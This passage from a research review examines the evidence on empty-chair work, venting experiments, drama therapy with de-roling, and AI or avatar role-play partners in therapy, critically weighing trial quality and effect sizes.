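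Greenberg, Warwar and Malcolm (2008), in *Differential effects of emotion-focused therapy and psychoeducation in facilitating forgiveness*, ran a similar trial with 46 clients, 23 in each condition, who had been emotionally injured by someone important to them. York University's press release *Forgiveness a cure for emotional injury reveals York U. study* (2002) describes a similar comparison by Greenberg's team with 38 people whose injuries came from betrayal, criticism, neglect, abandonment or physical abuse.

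In the 2008 trial, the therapy clients had weekly individual sessions for 12 weeks, while the others attended a psychoeducation group. The therapy clients improved more on all measures of forgiveness and letting go, and on general symptoms and their main complaints. The researchers also measured depression, but their summary doesn't list an advantage for therapy on that measure. Ottingerová and colleagues report that the therapy group was still ahead on symptoms at the three-month follow-up.

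Some clients let go of their hurt and anger without forgiving the person who injured them, which fits the two endings of the invented dialogue. A therapist who treated forgiveness as the goal would have counted the daughter's second ending as a failure.

In *Resolving Unfinished Business*, Greenberg and Malcolm (2002) studied the sessions of 26 clients to see which steps were associated with a good outcome. Clients who expressed their unmet needs to the imagined person, and whose view of that person shifted, did better. Strong emotion also mattered, but as part of a sequence in which these steps followed.

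The result is consistent with the theory that reflection helps, but the study couldn't assign clients to change their view of the other person. Clients who were already recovering may have found it easier to ask for what they needed and to see that person more generously.

### Is it the chair?

In both trials that compared chairwork with psychoeducation, the two treatments differed in almost every way. Ottingerová and colleagues still list them among the five trials in their review that tested chairwork alone. The other 17 tested whole treatments that included chairwork, such as emotion-focused or trial-based cognitive therapy, and the reviewers accept that these trials can't isolate the effect of chairwork. The two trials from Greenberg's group have the same problem, because their clients had a full course of therapy with a trained therapist.

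The largest effect size in the review, 1.73, comes from a trial of therapies for depression with 66 clients, and its match with Pascual-Leone and Baher's figure seems to be a coincidence. It measures how much depression fell from before the chair-based therapy to after it. Clients who had cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on thoughts and behaviour, improved by 1.69, so the result is little evidence that the chairs themselves made a difference.

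A better test changes only the technique and keeps as much else as possible the same. *The differential effects of the empty chair dialogue and cognitive restructuring*, a University of Ottawa thesis, compared the empty chair with helping clients question the beliefs behind their lingering anger toward someone important. Four therapists trained in both methods and each saw ten clients. Since the same therapists used both methods, a gifted therapist could not have tilted the result toward one of them. The researcher expected the empty chair to work better, but Ottingerová and colleagues report that the trial found no evidence that it did.

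Another trial in the review had 50 people who couldn't decide whether to leave their partner. Half used two chairs and half a structured decision exercise. Chairwork stirred up more emotion in the session (*d* = 0.72), but it did not clarify the problem any better, and ambivalence fell about equally in both groups. People who had been undecided for more than a year did better at first with the decision exercise. This is a reason not to judge a chair session by how intense it looks. In a trial with 48 people who were undecided about their careers, however, two chairs worked better than problem-solving.

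The review's trial for survivors of childhood abuse comes closest to testing the empty chair itself. All 45 clients had emotion-focused therapy. Some confronted the abuser in an empty chair, while the others explored the same memories with the therapist and imagined the abuser in their mind's eye. Both groups improved about equally and kept their gains for 6 to 18 months, but 20 percent of the chair group dropped out, compared with 7 percent of the other group. In groups that small, the difference is a few people, but it is reason enough to offer abuse survivors an alternative.

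Trials for depression have had mixed results. Researchers compared a warm, client-centred therapy with the same kind of therapy plus techniques such as chairwork. In one trial with 34 adults, the added techniques made no difference to depression at the end of treatment. They brought greater gains in self-esteem and relationships, but the other group caught up within six months. In a later study that followed 43 people for 18 months, those who had received the added techniques relapsed less often. Together, the results suggest that chairwork brings some benefits sooner and protects people from relapse for longer.

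The clearest advantage came in a trial with 119 Bosnian women whose husbands had died or gone missing in the war. They met in groups for seven weeks. In some groups the women talked about their husbands, and in others they took turns talking to their husbands, imagined in an empty chair. Both kinds of group helped, but the women who used the chair had less traumatic grief afterwards (*d* = 0.37) and were much less likely to avoid reminders (*d* = 0.73). Since both kinds of group offered company and a chance to talk about the loss, speaking directly to the husband plausibly explains the difference.

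King, in *The differential effects of empathic reflection and empathic reflection plus the gestalt...*, made a similar comparison with twenty-eight counselling students who had unfinished business. Each had two sessions of empathic listening, either alone or combined with the empty chair. Those who used the chair became more tolerant of the other person.

The comparison in the review most relevant to the daughter, though, involved 32 young adults who were angry with their parents. Half had emotion-focused therapy, and the other half had family therapy that the parent attended. Anger fell in both groups, but only those who met with their parent became less avoidant in close relationships. Talking to an imagined father may be enough for a client who wants to stop being angry, but it seems that a client who wants to get close to people again may gain something from meeting with the real one.

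None of these trials tested whether clients who changed chairs and answered did better than clients who only spoke to the empty chair. They therefore can't show what the role reversal itself adds, even where the dialogue clearly helped.

The quality of the research is another reason for caution. Ottingerová and colleagues rated only two of the 22 trials as having a low risk of bias, one of therapy for binge eating and one of a brief online course for social anxiety. They rated 14 as high risk and said eight raised some concerns. Those figures add up to 24, so at least one is wrong, but most of the trials clearly had serious weaknesses. Missing data and the lack of a plan registered in advance were common. As in the psychodrama trials, clients also knew which treatment they were getting and mostly rated their own progress.

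Evidence for brief chairwork with an inner critic is even more preliminary. *Working with the inner critic in patients with depression using chairwork* (Kroener, Mahler and Sosic-Vasic, 2024) reports a pilot in which seven patients had three 90-minute sessions. The patients also stood beside the therapist and looked at the two chairs from outside, much as a protagonist watches in the mirror technique. A month later they were less depressed and more compassionate toward themselves, and none had dropped out. The pilot shows that patients will accept such a short treatment, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the treatment works.

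### What clients say about it

Talking to a chair can feel strange, which outcome scores don't show. *Chairwork in schema therapy for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Josek, Schaich and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 29 patients about their experience. Borderline personality disorder involves unstable emotions and relationships. Schema therapy treats it partly through dialogues between the patient's "modes", such as a vulnerable child and a punishing parent, so most of this chairwork was between parts of the patient rather than with an absent person.

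Two-thirds of the patients found it hard to get started, and 11 of the 29 felt embarrassed or ashamed. "I don't want to talk to chairs," one said. Others feared the emotions that might come up. Straight after chairwork, about half described emotional pain and nine described relief. A researcher who measured distress at that point might have concluded that chairwork harmed many of them.

Over the longer term, all 29 patients reported benefits, and 83 percent thought these outweighed the drawbacks. Ten said they found it easier to take other people's perspective. One had come to understand her parents better and had stopped holding some things against them. Role reversal is meant to produce this kind of change, but this treatment mostly used other kinds of dialogue.

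The interviews can't show that chairwork caused these changes. The patients had been having schema therapy for months, usually with other techniques as well, and nobody asked a comparison group the same questions. Only two of the 29 had dropped out of therapy, so people who gave up on it early are barely represented.

The patients were clearer about what they wanted from the therapist. Twenty-six valued safety, warmth and encouragement, and 15 valued clear guidance. Nearly half said it helped when the therapist suggested words when they were stuck, so the client does not always write the whole dialogue. Eighteen stressed the need for time afterwards to talk about what had happened. Three felt that the therapist had pushed them too hard, including one who wanted to stop and was told there were still five minutes left.

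Bell, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *Bringing the Inside Out and the Outside in*, asked about the therapist's part. They interviewed 21 people with depression in Greater Manchester immediately after a session of chairwork in compassion-focused therapy, which aims to build a kinder relationship with oneself. In the session, the clients had moved between their critical and criticised selves, or between their anxious, angry and sad selves, and then answered as their compassionate self.

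Clients described the therapist as a director who told them where to sit and whom to address, and many found that this made the exercise manageable. One client, James, needed repeated instructions to get "back on track" when he began to avoid the task. Another, Sarah, said that being guided and supported "allowed you to feel safe doing it". Clients also said they needed to trust the therapist before they could let go.

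Therapists disagree about how strong the relationship between therapist and client must be before chairwork begins. Bell and colleagues quote Elliott and Greenberg's view that chairwork "simply won't work" without a strong, caring relationship. But they also cite Pugh, who offers single sessions of chairwork to people he has never met and has suggested that trust can grow out of the exercise. The interviews suggest that trust matters, but every client had a therapist in the room, so the interviews can't show how chairwork would have gone without one.

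One variation on the technique brings that support into the dialogue. Holmström describes chairwork in which a trainer acts as an "empathic other" while a participant works through unfinished business. With this support, the participant explored her feelings more widely, expressed an unmet need, and came to see herself and the other person differently. This is again a single case, but it suggests a way to help the many clients who find it difficult to talk to a chair.

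Researchers in Portugal have tried removing most of the therapist's part. The clinical trials registry entry *Empty chair task for interpersonal emotional injury* (ISRCTN, 2023) describes two 90-minute online group sessions in which recorded instructions guide each participant through an empty-chair dialogue. A psychologist is present in case someone becomes distressed, but doesn't lead the dialogue. The daughter would still hear instructions to speak to her father and say what she needed, but those instructions would stay the same if she shrugged and changed the subject.

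The researchers excluded people with moderate or severe mental health problems and planned to compare the sessions with a waiting list. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The trial's last measurement comes two weeks after the second session, so even a good result would not show whether any change lasts beyond that.

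## Venting experiments: whether emotional release helps by itself

The daughter can shout at an empty chair without a therapist, a group or recorded instructions. If the shouting itself helps, much of what therapists add to it is unnecessary. The core of catharsis theory is the belief that emotional release helps. The theory has a simple version and a more demanding one.

In the simple version of the theory, an unexpressed feeling builds up like pressure in a closed container, and expressing it lets the pressure out. Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, who based a treatment for hysteria on this idea in the 1890s, thought that an injured person gets full relief only from an adequate reaction, such as revenge. If the theory is right, the daughter should be less angry with her father after shouting, and less inclined to hurt him, than if she had sat quietly, whether or not she has understood anything.

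Moreno thought integration had to follow emotional release. The Greek word *katharsis* covered both ideas, since it meant purging the body in medicine and could mean rebirth into a new state in religion. If the daughter shouts and stays just as angry, that doesn't disprove Moreno's claim, because she may not have integrated anything yet. The claim is hard to test because if therapists infer integration from a client's improvement, no result can prove them wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure the client's new understanding separately from the improvement.

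### The punching bag

An early experiment counted against the idea that emotional release helps by itself. Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame* (2002) describes a 1959 study in which people were insulted and half of them then pounded nails for ten minutes. Those who hammered were more hostile afterwards toward the person who had insulted them.

Bushman's own experiment was much larger, with 600 students. Each wrote a paragraph on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!" They believed the comment came from another student, who did not exist. Two hundred students then put on boxing gloves and hit a 70-pound punching bag for as long as they liked, while looking at a photograph of their supposed critic and thinking about that person. Another 200 hit the bag while looking at a picture of someone exercising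 and thinking about getting fit. The last 200 sat quietly for two minutes.

The students rated their anger on 15 adjectives, for a total score between 15 and 75. Those who had thought about the critic averaged 29.8, those who had thought about fitness 27.3, and those who had sat still 26.3. The difference between the first and last groups is modest (*d* = 0.31), but catharsis theory predicts that the first group would be less angry, not more. The students could also blast the critic with loud noise in a reaction-time game. In that game, the group that had thought about the critic was more aggressive than the group that had sat still (*d* = 0.30). The fitness group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

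Bushman compares venting to using gasoline to put out a fire, but the experiment's design doesn't fully support that comparison. No group thought about the critic without hitting the bag, so the thinking may account for all of the extra anger. Students who hit the bag while thinking about fitness were about as angry as those who did nothing, so the punching did not help. Bushman also didn't measure anger between the insult and the punching, so it may have risen or just faded more slowly.

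### Working up and calming down

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 research reports with 10,189 participants. It compared activities that raise physical arousal, such as running or hitting things, with activities that lower it, such as relaxation, slow breathing and meditation. Its effect size, *g*, has the same interpretation as *d*, and negative values mean less anger, hostility or aggression.

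Calming activities had an average effect of −0.63, and arousing ones had an average effect of −0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, calming activities would lower scores by about six points and arousing ones by about a fifth of a point.

The average for arousing activities combines very different results. Jogging increased anger (0.71) and ball sports reduced it (−0.36). Punching or kicking an object, the activity closest to venting, had an effect of −0.13, which was not significant and was based on only seven effect sizes. The pooled evidence therefore doesn't show that hitting things helps or that it does harm. None of the arousing activities reported separately involved telling anyone how one felt.

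The evidence for calming activities also has gaps. Their effect was only −0.22 among people whom researchers had provoked beforehand, which narrowly missed statistical significance, compared with −0.68 among unprovoked people. When someone else rated the participants' anger or aggression, the effect shrank to −0.10. Calming activities worked better when they had a mental component (−0.73 versus −0.34). Arousing activities did not, but their mental component could be competitiveness or the discipline of a martial art, which has little to do with understanding why one is angry.

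### From the laboratory to the therapy room

A student's anger at a stranger's comment would probably fade within the hour, so the experiment can only test whether punching speeds that up. The daughter's anger, by contrast, has lasted four years. The students also punched the bag alone, and nobody asked them why the insult hurt or what they would have wanted instead.

Part of the result does apply to the empty chair. If the daughter pictures her father's face and shouts "You're selfish" for ten minutes, she is doing much the same as the students who thought about their critic. A therapist who only lets her shout may be helping her practise her anger. The emotion-focused therapist in the invented session instead asked what hurt and what she had needed.

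Bushman reports that a 1977 review by Geen and Quanty concluded that venting can lower physical arousal, but only if people express their anger directly to whoever provoked them and don't expect retaliation. Venting at a substitute target doesn't work. An imagined father can't retaliate, but he is a substitute for the real one, so the review suggests that venting at him wouldn't lower arousal.

Even so, talking to an empty chair may not have the same effect as hitting a punching bag. In *The effect of the ABCs of Rational Emotive Therapy*, Conoley, Conoley and colleagues tested the empty chair technique on anger in 61 female students and found that it lowered their blood pressure. Rational emotive therapy, which questions the beliefs behind a feeling, also lowered it, so people can get this effect without addressing an imagined opponent.

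### What happens in sessions that help

Some therapy researchers have instead started with clients who improved and looked at what they did in their sessions. In Greenberg and Malcolm's study, strong emotion went along with resolving unfinished business, which would be surprising if arousal only increased anger. The steps toward resolution, such as voicing an unmet need, predicted outcome better than the working alliance (the bond and cooperation between client and therapist). This makes it less likely that the successful clients were just the ones who got on best with their therapists.

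Emotional arousal does not seem to be enough by itself, though. In people who were unsure about leaving their partner, two-chair work stirred up more emotion than a decision exercise did, but left them no clearer.

The Experiencing Scale helps separate arousal from reflection because it rates what clients do with their feelings rather than how loudly they express them. *The Role of Emotional Processing Across Psychological Therapies* (Isgar, 2024) describes its seven levels. The daughter's lines are invented.

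| Level | What the client does | What the daughter might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Talks about outside events with nothing personal | "Men of that generation listen to a lot of radio." |
| 2 | Describes events she took part in | "I told him about the divorce and he turned on the radio." |
| 3 | Adds a brief reaction | "He turned on the radio and I was furious." |
| 4 | Speaks from her own point of view, with several feelings | "I was furious, but I felt small too. I always go quiet when he does that." |
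| 5 | Defines a problem in her feelings and explores it | "Why do I still need him on my side when I know he won't be?" |
| 6 | Brings her feelings together in a way that resolves something | "I stayed angry so I wouldn't notice how much I wanted him to turn round. I can want that and stop waiting for it." |
| 7 | Uses the new understanding to explore further | "I do it with friends as well. I keep my coat on so I can leave first." |

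Raters score each turn of speech, then take either the client's most common level or the highest one she reached. The second line stays at level 2 however loudly the daughter shouts it.

Clients who reach higher levels of experiencing tend to do better in therapy. *Does the depth of client experiencing predict good psychotherapy outcomes* (Yeryomenko, 2012) pooled 11 studies with 458 clients in total. The best predictor was the highest level that clients reached in the middle phase of therapy, which correlated with outcome at *r* = 0.24. (A correlation, *r*, is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.) In the version that Pascual-Leone and Yeryomenko published in 2016, the correlation was 0.25.

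Isgar criticises that version for combining early sessions with late ones and the most common levels with the highest, and for not judging the quality of the studies. Isgar's update analysed the two kinds of score separately and found correlations of 0.33 for the most common level and 0.34 for the highest. The first estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.52. Isgar also found that several papers had reused the same data, so the literature covers fewer clients than readers might assume from the number of publications.

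Research on insight gives a similar figure, a correlation with outcome of *r* = 0.31 across 23 effect sizes from 1,112 patients. Insight here meant understanding how their past was connected to their present, what their relationships were typically like, and how trouble with other people was linked to their feelings and symptoms. This is close to what this report calls reflection, although a patient could score well without seeing any particular person differently. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of patients with above-average insight would have an above-average outcome, compared with about 40% of those with below-average insight.

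### Why the correlations don't prove cause

The daughter may sleep better because she has understood her father, or she may understand him because she sleeps better and can think about him without panicking. Such influences can run both ways. In *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022), a better alliance between client and therapist was followed by fewer symptoms, and fewer symptoms by a better alliance.

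Insight and recovery could also share a cause. A client with supportive friends, or a milder problem at the start, might find it easier to reflect and might recover faster whatever the therapist did. Measurement can also make the link look stronger than it is. In five of the 23 insight results, researchers measured insight and outcome in the same session, and a client who leaves in a good mood may rate both highly.

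Sorting clients by how their sessions went has the same weakness. In *Resolving decisional conflict by Gestalt two-chair dialogue*, Greenberg and Webster gave 31 clients a six-week programme for a difficult decision. They called clients "resolvers" if one side of the dialogue criticised, the other expressed feelings and wants, and the critic then softened. *The resolution of decisional conflict* (1981), a thesis on what appear to be the same clients, reports that resolvers later accepted themselves more and made more progress toward their goals. But being nearly ready to decide may have helped these clients both to soften and to do better afterwards.

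To show that reflection causes improvement, researchers would have to increase it in a randomly chosen group, then show that it rose before the symptoms fell and that the treatment's advantage shrinks once they account for that rise. Ulberg and colleagues have come closer than most, finding that a gain in insight helped to explain why one kind of therapist interpretation improved patients' relationships.

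The chairwork trials are a rougher test, and their results are not encouraging. In Pascual-Leone and Baher's meta-analysis, a single session of chairwork deepened clients' experiencing much more than empathic listening did, but symptoms changed no more than after other methods. The two results come from different comparisons, and one session may be too short for deeper experiencing to reduce symptoms. But if deeper experiencing reliably caused relief, symptoms would probably have improved at least slightly more than with other methods.

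### Telling release from reflection

Tears and shouting are a poor guide to whether a role-play session is helping, but the process research is still good enough to suggest what to look for instead, whether a chair, a group member or a language model stands in for the father.

A better sign is that the client has put a need into words. The daughter could call her father selfish all afternoon without telling him, or herself, what was missing. She names it when she says, "I needed you on my side." A recording or chat log will show whether she said something like this and who said it first. The order matters because a client who only agrees with a need that the therapist or model suggested may not have found it for herself.

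Her view of herself or her father should also have changed, though the new view need not be kinder. To check this, she could write an account of the quarrel from his side before the session and another after it, and raters could compare the two. Asking her whether she gained insight is a weaker test, since people can feel surer about someone without understanding them any better.

Studies also need to follow up with clients later, because a difference found right after treatment may not last. In the trial where four therapists used both the empty chair and cognitive restructuring, in which clients question their beliefs, the restructuring group saw the other person less negatively right after treatment than the empty-chair group. A week later, the two groups no longer differed.

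How long a follow-up should be depends on the claim. Paivio and Greenberg followed their therapy clients for a year, while the role-play in which a language model guided people through a refugee's journey had a follow-up at two weeks. A two-week follow-up can show that a new view outlasted the mood of the session, but not that it would last through the daughter's next phone call with her father.

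## Drama therapy: speaking through a fictional role and leaving it

In psychodrama and at the empty chair, the daughter works on her own quarrel with her father. A drama therapist would more likely give her a fictional quarrel. She might play King Lear, who asks his three daughters how much they love him and banishes the youngest, Cordelia, when she won't flatter him. Drama therapists also use improvised scenes, masks, puppets and fairy tales. In an example from Drama Therapy Central's *Key Principles*, a child plays Gretel, abandoned in the forest, and can explore how it feels to be punished by a parent without having to play herself.

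Kedem-Tahar and Kellermann (1996), in *Psychodrama and Drama Therapy*, describe how the drama therapist Sue Jennings brought *Antigone* to a group. The members explored father-daughter and sister relationships in general, and agreed not to interpret anything in terms of their own families. A psychodramatist would be unlikely to accept that rule, because in psychodrama an imaginary scene is usually a warm-up, after which the director encourages people to re-enact whatever it reminded them of in their own lives.

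Drama therapy and psychodrama may use the same technique but stop at different points. In either one, a mother who is having trouble with her teenage son might talk to him in an empty chair. The drama therapist may consider the work complete once the mother has said what she was holding back, while a psychodramatist would probably put an auxiliary in the chair and suggest a role reversal.

Kedem-Tahar and Kellermann found that some drama therapists also saw little need to discuss a scene afterwards. One told them, "All required understanding comes from the dramatization itself." That may be true for some clients, but if nobody asks the client what she has understood, an observer can't tell whether she has reflected on the scene or just feels relieved. Other drama therapists make time for discussion, including Robert Landy, whose method has a phase for reflecting on the role.

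The boundary between psychodrama and drama therapy was already blurred in 1996. According to Kedem-Tahar and Kellermann, practitioners of each then regarded the other as part of their own field. Drama Therapy Central's *What is Drama Therapy?* still lists psychodrama among drama therapy's non-fictional methods.

If a daughter plays King Lear instead of her father in a role reversal, she speaks from a father's side of a quarrel without guessing what her own father felt, but she might not learn anything about him. Kedem-Tahar and Kellermann report that some drama therapists have a similar worry, that participants who stay with symbols never connect the experience to their own lives.

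### Too close, too far and in between

Landy's theory of aesthetic distance explains why a made-up role might help. At aesthetic distance, a client feels the emotion in a scene and can still observe what is going on. Landy describes such a person as both a "cognitive observer" and an "affective actor" (quoted in Arias, 2019, *In the Wings*). An under-distanced client feels too strongly to observe what is going on, while an over-distanced client can explain the problem but doesn't feel it.

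Suppose three members of a group take turns acting the scene in which Lear banishes Cordelia. Daniel, whose father threw him out at seventeen, plays Cordelia. When Lear tells her to go, Daniel begins to sob, calls Lear "Dad" and no longer hears the therapist. He is under-distanced, or too close to the role, so the therapist stops the scene and makes the story less like his own. Lear becomes an old bear driving a cub out of the den. *Creative Arts Therapies as Temporary Home for Refugees* notes that an animal figure is further from the self than a human one. The therapist could also offer Daniel a stronger part, such as Kent, the nobleman who tells Lear he is wrong.

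Helen, whose mother left when she was nine, speaks Cordelia's lines in a level voice and then explains that the scene is really about inheritance. She is over-distanced. The therapist asks her to bring a photograph of herself at eight and write a letter to the girl in it. Another group member reads the letter aloud, so that Helen hears her own words in someone else's voice. Arias describes a similar exercise for clients who feel cut off from a trauma.

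The daughter plays Lear and holds a map of the kingdom. Her voice shakes as she banishes Cordelia, and she says, "He's reading the map so he doesn't have to look at her." She is upset, but she can also see what Lear is doing. The therapist leaves the daughter's distance from the role as it is and asks Lear what he would see if he put the map down. If she began to sob like Daniel or lecture like Helen, the therapist would adjust that distance. Nobody has mentioned a radio, and a drama therapist might never bring it up.

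In this theory, strong emotion isn't enough for catharsis. *A practical development protocol for evidence-based digital integrative arts therapy content* places catharsis at the balance point between too much distance and too little. Hitting a punching bag while thinking about a critic would probably be under-distanced, so Bushman's results wouldn't be evidence against the theory.

It is less clear what evidence would count against the theory of aesthetic distance. *Aesthetic distance* (2025) reports interviews with 20 experienced drama therapists and psychodramatists, who saw the concept as having many dimensions and used various kinds of expression to judge a client's distance. The model built on those interviews treats aesthetic distance as both a cause of change and a result of therapy. If therapists recognise the right distance by the insight that comes with it, insight will always seem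 to occur at the right distance. Testing the theory would require raters to score distance from recordings without knowing how the clients fared, much as they do with the Experiencing Scale.

### Leaving the role

After playing Lear for twenty minutes, the daughter needs to leave the role, a process called de-roling. In Arias's summary, Jennings divides de-roling into three parts: separating from the role, moving back into ordinary space, and taking in what the client has learned.

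To leave the role, the daughter gives the map back to the therapist and shakes out her arms. She steps over the tape that marks the edge of the stage, says her own name and names one way she differs from Lear: "I'd have let her finish." Then she sits down with the group and tells them what she noticed about the map. Other clients might leave the room for a minute or imagine dropping a leftover feeling into a bin.

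*Persona non grata* (Drama Therapy Review, 2017), a systematic review of writing on de-roling, found that it serves five purposes: helping people move out of the enactment, share and reflect on it, let go of the character or an unpleasant sensation, set boundaries, and integrate what they learned. These aims can conflict. A timid client who has played Kent may want to leave Kent's anger behind but keep some of his nerve, so it would be a mistake to brush off the whole character.

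De-roling addresses the concern that a role may linger. Arias quotes an acting student, interviewed for a 1999 study, who walked around campus with a character's gait and "this bad attitude that this character has about everything". What carries over isn't always harmful. Arias, who also trained as an actor, recalls picking up some confidence from a confident character.

Some people seem to leave a role quite easily. *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience* reports discussions with people who play patients so that medical students can practise. One had performed a scene about breaking bad news about twenty-eight times and didn't find it taxing, "because I'm not drawing on any personal thing". Another described actors taking the character off like a coat and hanging it up. The daughter draws on something personal even when she plays Lear, and would do so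 more if she played her own father, which suggests that she needs a deliberate exit more than the simulated patients do.

This is still weak evidence for any particular technique. Arias found no strict guidelines on how to de-role, and the systematic review describes what therapists use de-roling for but doesn't measure its effects. Researchers could test those effects with a fairly simple experiment. They could randomly assign sessions to end with either de-roling or an equally long chat, then ask participants the next day about their mood and any trace of the role. Until then, de-roling is an easy precaution. Bailey, who teaches it at Kansas State University, told the university that drama therapists use it "all the time" because their clients are very vulnerable.

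### Good averages from weak studies

*Effectiveness of Drama-Based Therapies on Mental Health Outcomes* (Orkibi, Keisari and colleagues, 2023) pooled 30 controlled studies of psychodrama and drama therapy with 1,567 participants. The average effect was *d* = 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.64), or about 5 points on the distress scale from the invented trial.

The effects of psychodrama and drama therapy didn't differ significantly, and no other characteristic the researchers tested made a significant difference. It may still matter whether the daughter plays Lear or her father, because 30 studies of different clients and problems could easily miss a modest difference, and nobody randomly assigned people to fiction or their own scenes across those studies. The average effect also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

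*Impact of theatre interventions on mental health* (2026) reports reductions in adults of 0.45 for anxiety, 0.79 for depression and 0.82 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). These figures measure change from before to after the intervention, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.50 and don't show that theatre works better than the therapies Orkibi and colleagues reviewed. The PTSD figure comes from only six studies, and most studies in the review had a high risk of bias or raised some concerns about it.

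*Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma* (Oliver, Grummitt and colleagues, October 2026) draws a more guarded conclusion about people exposed to trauma. It covers 26 studies with 1,234 such people. Only three of the studies were randomised, and only ten had a comparison group.

The results varied by symptom. All three comparative studies of PTSD reported a reduction. Four of the five studies of anxiety found no clear difference between the groups, and neither of the two studies of depression found a solid benefit. The randomised trial with flood-affected children in Nigeria reported less PTSD and anxiety after drama therapy than in the comparison conditions, but drama therapy and music therapy didn't differ significantly on anxiety, so playing a role may not have been what reduced the children's anxiety. In a single case that combined drama therapy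 with schema therapy in a forensic setting, the patient became less aggressive but lonelier.

Oliver and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three symptoms. In the grading system they used, this means the real effect may be very different from the measured one. Nineteen of the 26 studies took their last measurement when the programme ended, including all eight studies of drama therapy proper. The two studies with follow-ups of more than a year were both of psychodrama and covered five people in total.

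Evidence can show a favourable average effect and still deserve a rating of very low certainty. Suppose drama therapy lowers distress by 2 points, but every study overstates the benefit by 3 points because clients expect to feel better and rate themselves. Pooling thirty such studies would give a benefit of 5 points with a narrow confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for an error that all the studies share. The true benefit could also be larger than the average if many of the comparison groups received something that helped.

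Low certainty means that a few good trials could change the estimate a lot, not that drama therapy fails. The reviews' findings also differ partly because Orkibi and colleagues pooled controlled studies of many problems, while Oliver and colleagues looked only at trauma and included single cases. Oliver and colleagues conclude that the evidence should not yet guide treatment recommendations. Trauma also has established treatments, which a client would give up by choosing drama therapy instead.

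Therapists in several programmes said that fiction or aesthetic distance made traumatic material manageable, but none of the trauma studies directly tested why the treatment might work.

Interviews offer some evidence that drama therapy helps clients reflect. *Client experiences of drama therapy* (Constien, Khanna and Wiberg, 2025) combines 20 qualitative studies covering 302 clients. Clients said that exploring their inner experiences symbolically gave them new insights and perspectives, though others found the activities uncomfortable or irrelevant. These self-reports are closer to a measure of reflection than symptom scores are, but they don't show that the insights lasted. Constien and colleagues also warn that studies under-report such obstacles and that the people interviewed aren't representative.

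Ahmed and Tyrer (2025) examined harm directly in *The benefits and hazards of psychodrama in the management of mental illness*, interviewing five men who had rehearsed or performed plays as part of their treatment. The men described insight and a sense of belonging, but also the fear of failing in front of an audience. One felt so self-conscious that he gave up. Another said that when he was annoyed, he could overstate it and do things he normally wouldn't, which is a reason not to count every outburst as useful catharsis. Tyrer had written the plays and knew all five men, so they may have held back some criticism. Ahmed and Tyrer suggest screening people more carefully before offering them drama therapy.

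### The same role with an AI and with a person

*Measuring the "Interaction Gap" in Drama Therapy with AI* (Kang, 2026) proposes a new use for fictional roles, in which a client would play the same part once with an AI partner and once with a human one so that the differences between the performances can be studied. One suggested part is a character who must defend herself against an unjust accusation.

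Suppose the daughter defends this character firmly to the AI, but says "maybe" and "I think" in every other sentence to the human. Kang would treat both as performances and wouldn't conclude that the AI had brought out the daughter's true self. The difference might come from the pressure she feels when another person is judging her. Kang suggests comparing how much clients hedge and disclose, which topics they avoid, how long they pause and how they use their bodies. A text chat would lose much of this, so the AI partner should have a voice and a visual presence. Some clients should start with the AI and others with the human, with time between the sessions, because anyone may play a part differently the second time.

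Kang has not tried this with patients. The idea comes from interviews with actors who had used AI-generated questions to keep journals in character. One said that analysing a script with people could feel like an argument they had to win, but that they didn't feel this pressure with the AI. Kang points out that actors aren't patients. The AI in that study also only asked questions, so the interviews provide little evidence about acting a scene with an AI.

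Another difficulty is that the human and AI partners will say different things, so a client's response may not depend only on whether the partner is human. In *ANIMASK*, models playing characters tended to fall back on milder behaviour. If the AI accuser gives way sooner than the human one, the daughter will hedge less with it because she has less to defend against. Two human partners would also produce a gap, and researchers would need to know how large that usually is before interpreting the gap between human and AI. Kang expects each client's gap to follow a pattern across sessions. Repeating the sessions would help to rule out the effect of a bad day, but an AI that was gentler every time could still produce such a pattern.

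Measuring the gap might also eliminate it, because if the daughter knows that her therapist will study the AI session, she may be as guarded there as she is with a person. Kang considers having the system keep the transcript private and pass on only summary measures, or telling clients everything and studying how they perform when they know. The client could also look at the results herself, but she might misdiagnose herself.

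Kang wants the AI system's design to include de-roling, because a client also needs to leave the role after a session with an AI. A human partner can see that the daughter is still arguing as the accused character and help her stop. Kang doesn't specify what the system should do in the partner's place, or what happens if the daughter closes the program in the middle of her defence.

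## AVATAR therapy: the therapist speaks as the voice

Kang's AI partner has not yet been used with patients, but hundreds of patients have already argued with a computer-generated face in AVATAR therapy. Someone who hears a hostile voice talks to a digital head that looks and sounds like the speaker they hear. A therapist in another room supplies the words, and a human has done so in all of the testing. This is the most thoroughly tested use of technology to play a hostile other party.

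AVATAR therapy treats people with psychosis, who lose touch with reality and may hear voices that nobody else hears. Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2018) report in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* that about a quarter of people with psychotic conditions keep hearing voices despite treatment. They credit Julian Leff with inventing the therapy in 2008. Edwards, Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life* that people often believe their voice is more powerful than themselves. The therapy tries to change that relationship.

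AVATAR therapy isn't role reversal, because the patient never speaks as the voice. It is like having a therapist play the daughter's father throughout, except that software disguises the therapist.

### Building the face and the voice

Suppose a patient, Owen, has heard the same man's voice for nine years. It tells him "You're a waste of space" whenever he is about to leave the house. In the first session, he and his therapist spend about 20 minutes making an avatar of it. The software described in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) generates a set of faces from the basic features of the voice. Owen picks the closest one and adjusts its shape, colouring and hair. Patients can also choose a devil, a witch or a robot. Sliders then change features of the therapist's voice, such as pitch and roughness, until it resembles the one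 Owen hears.

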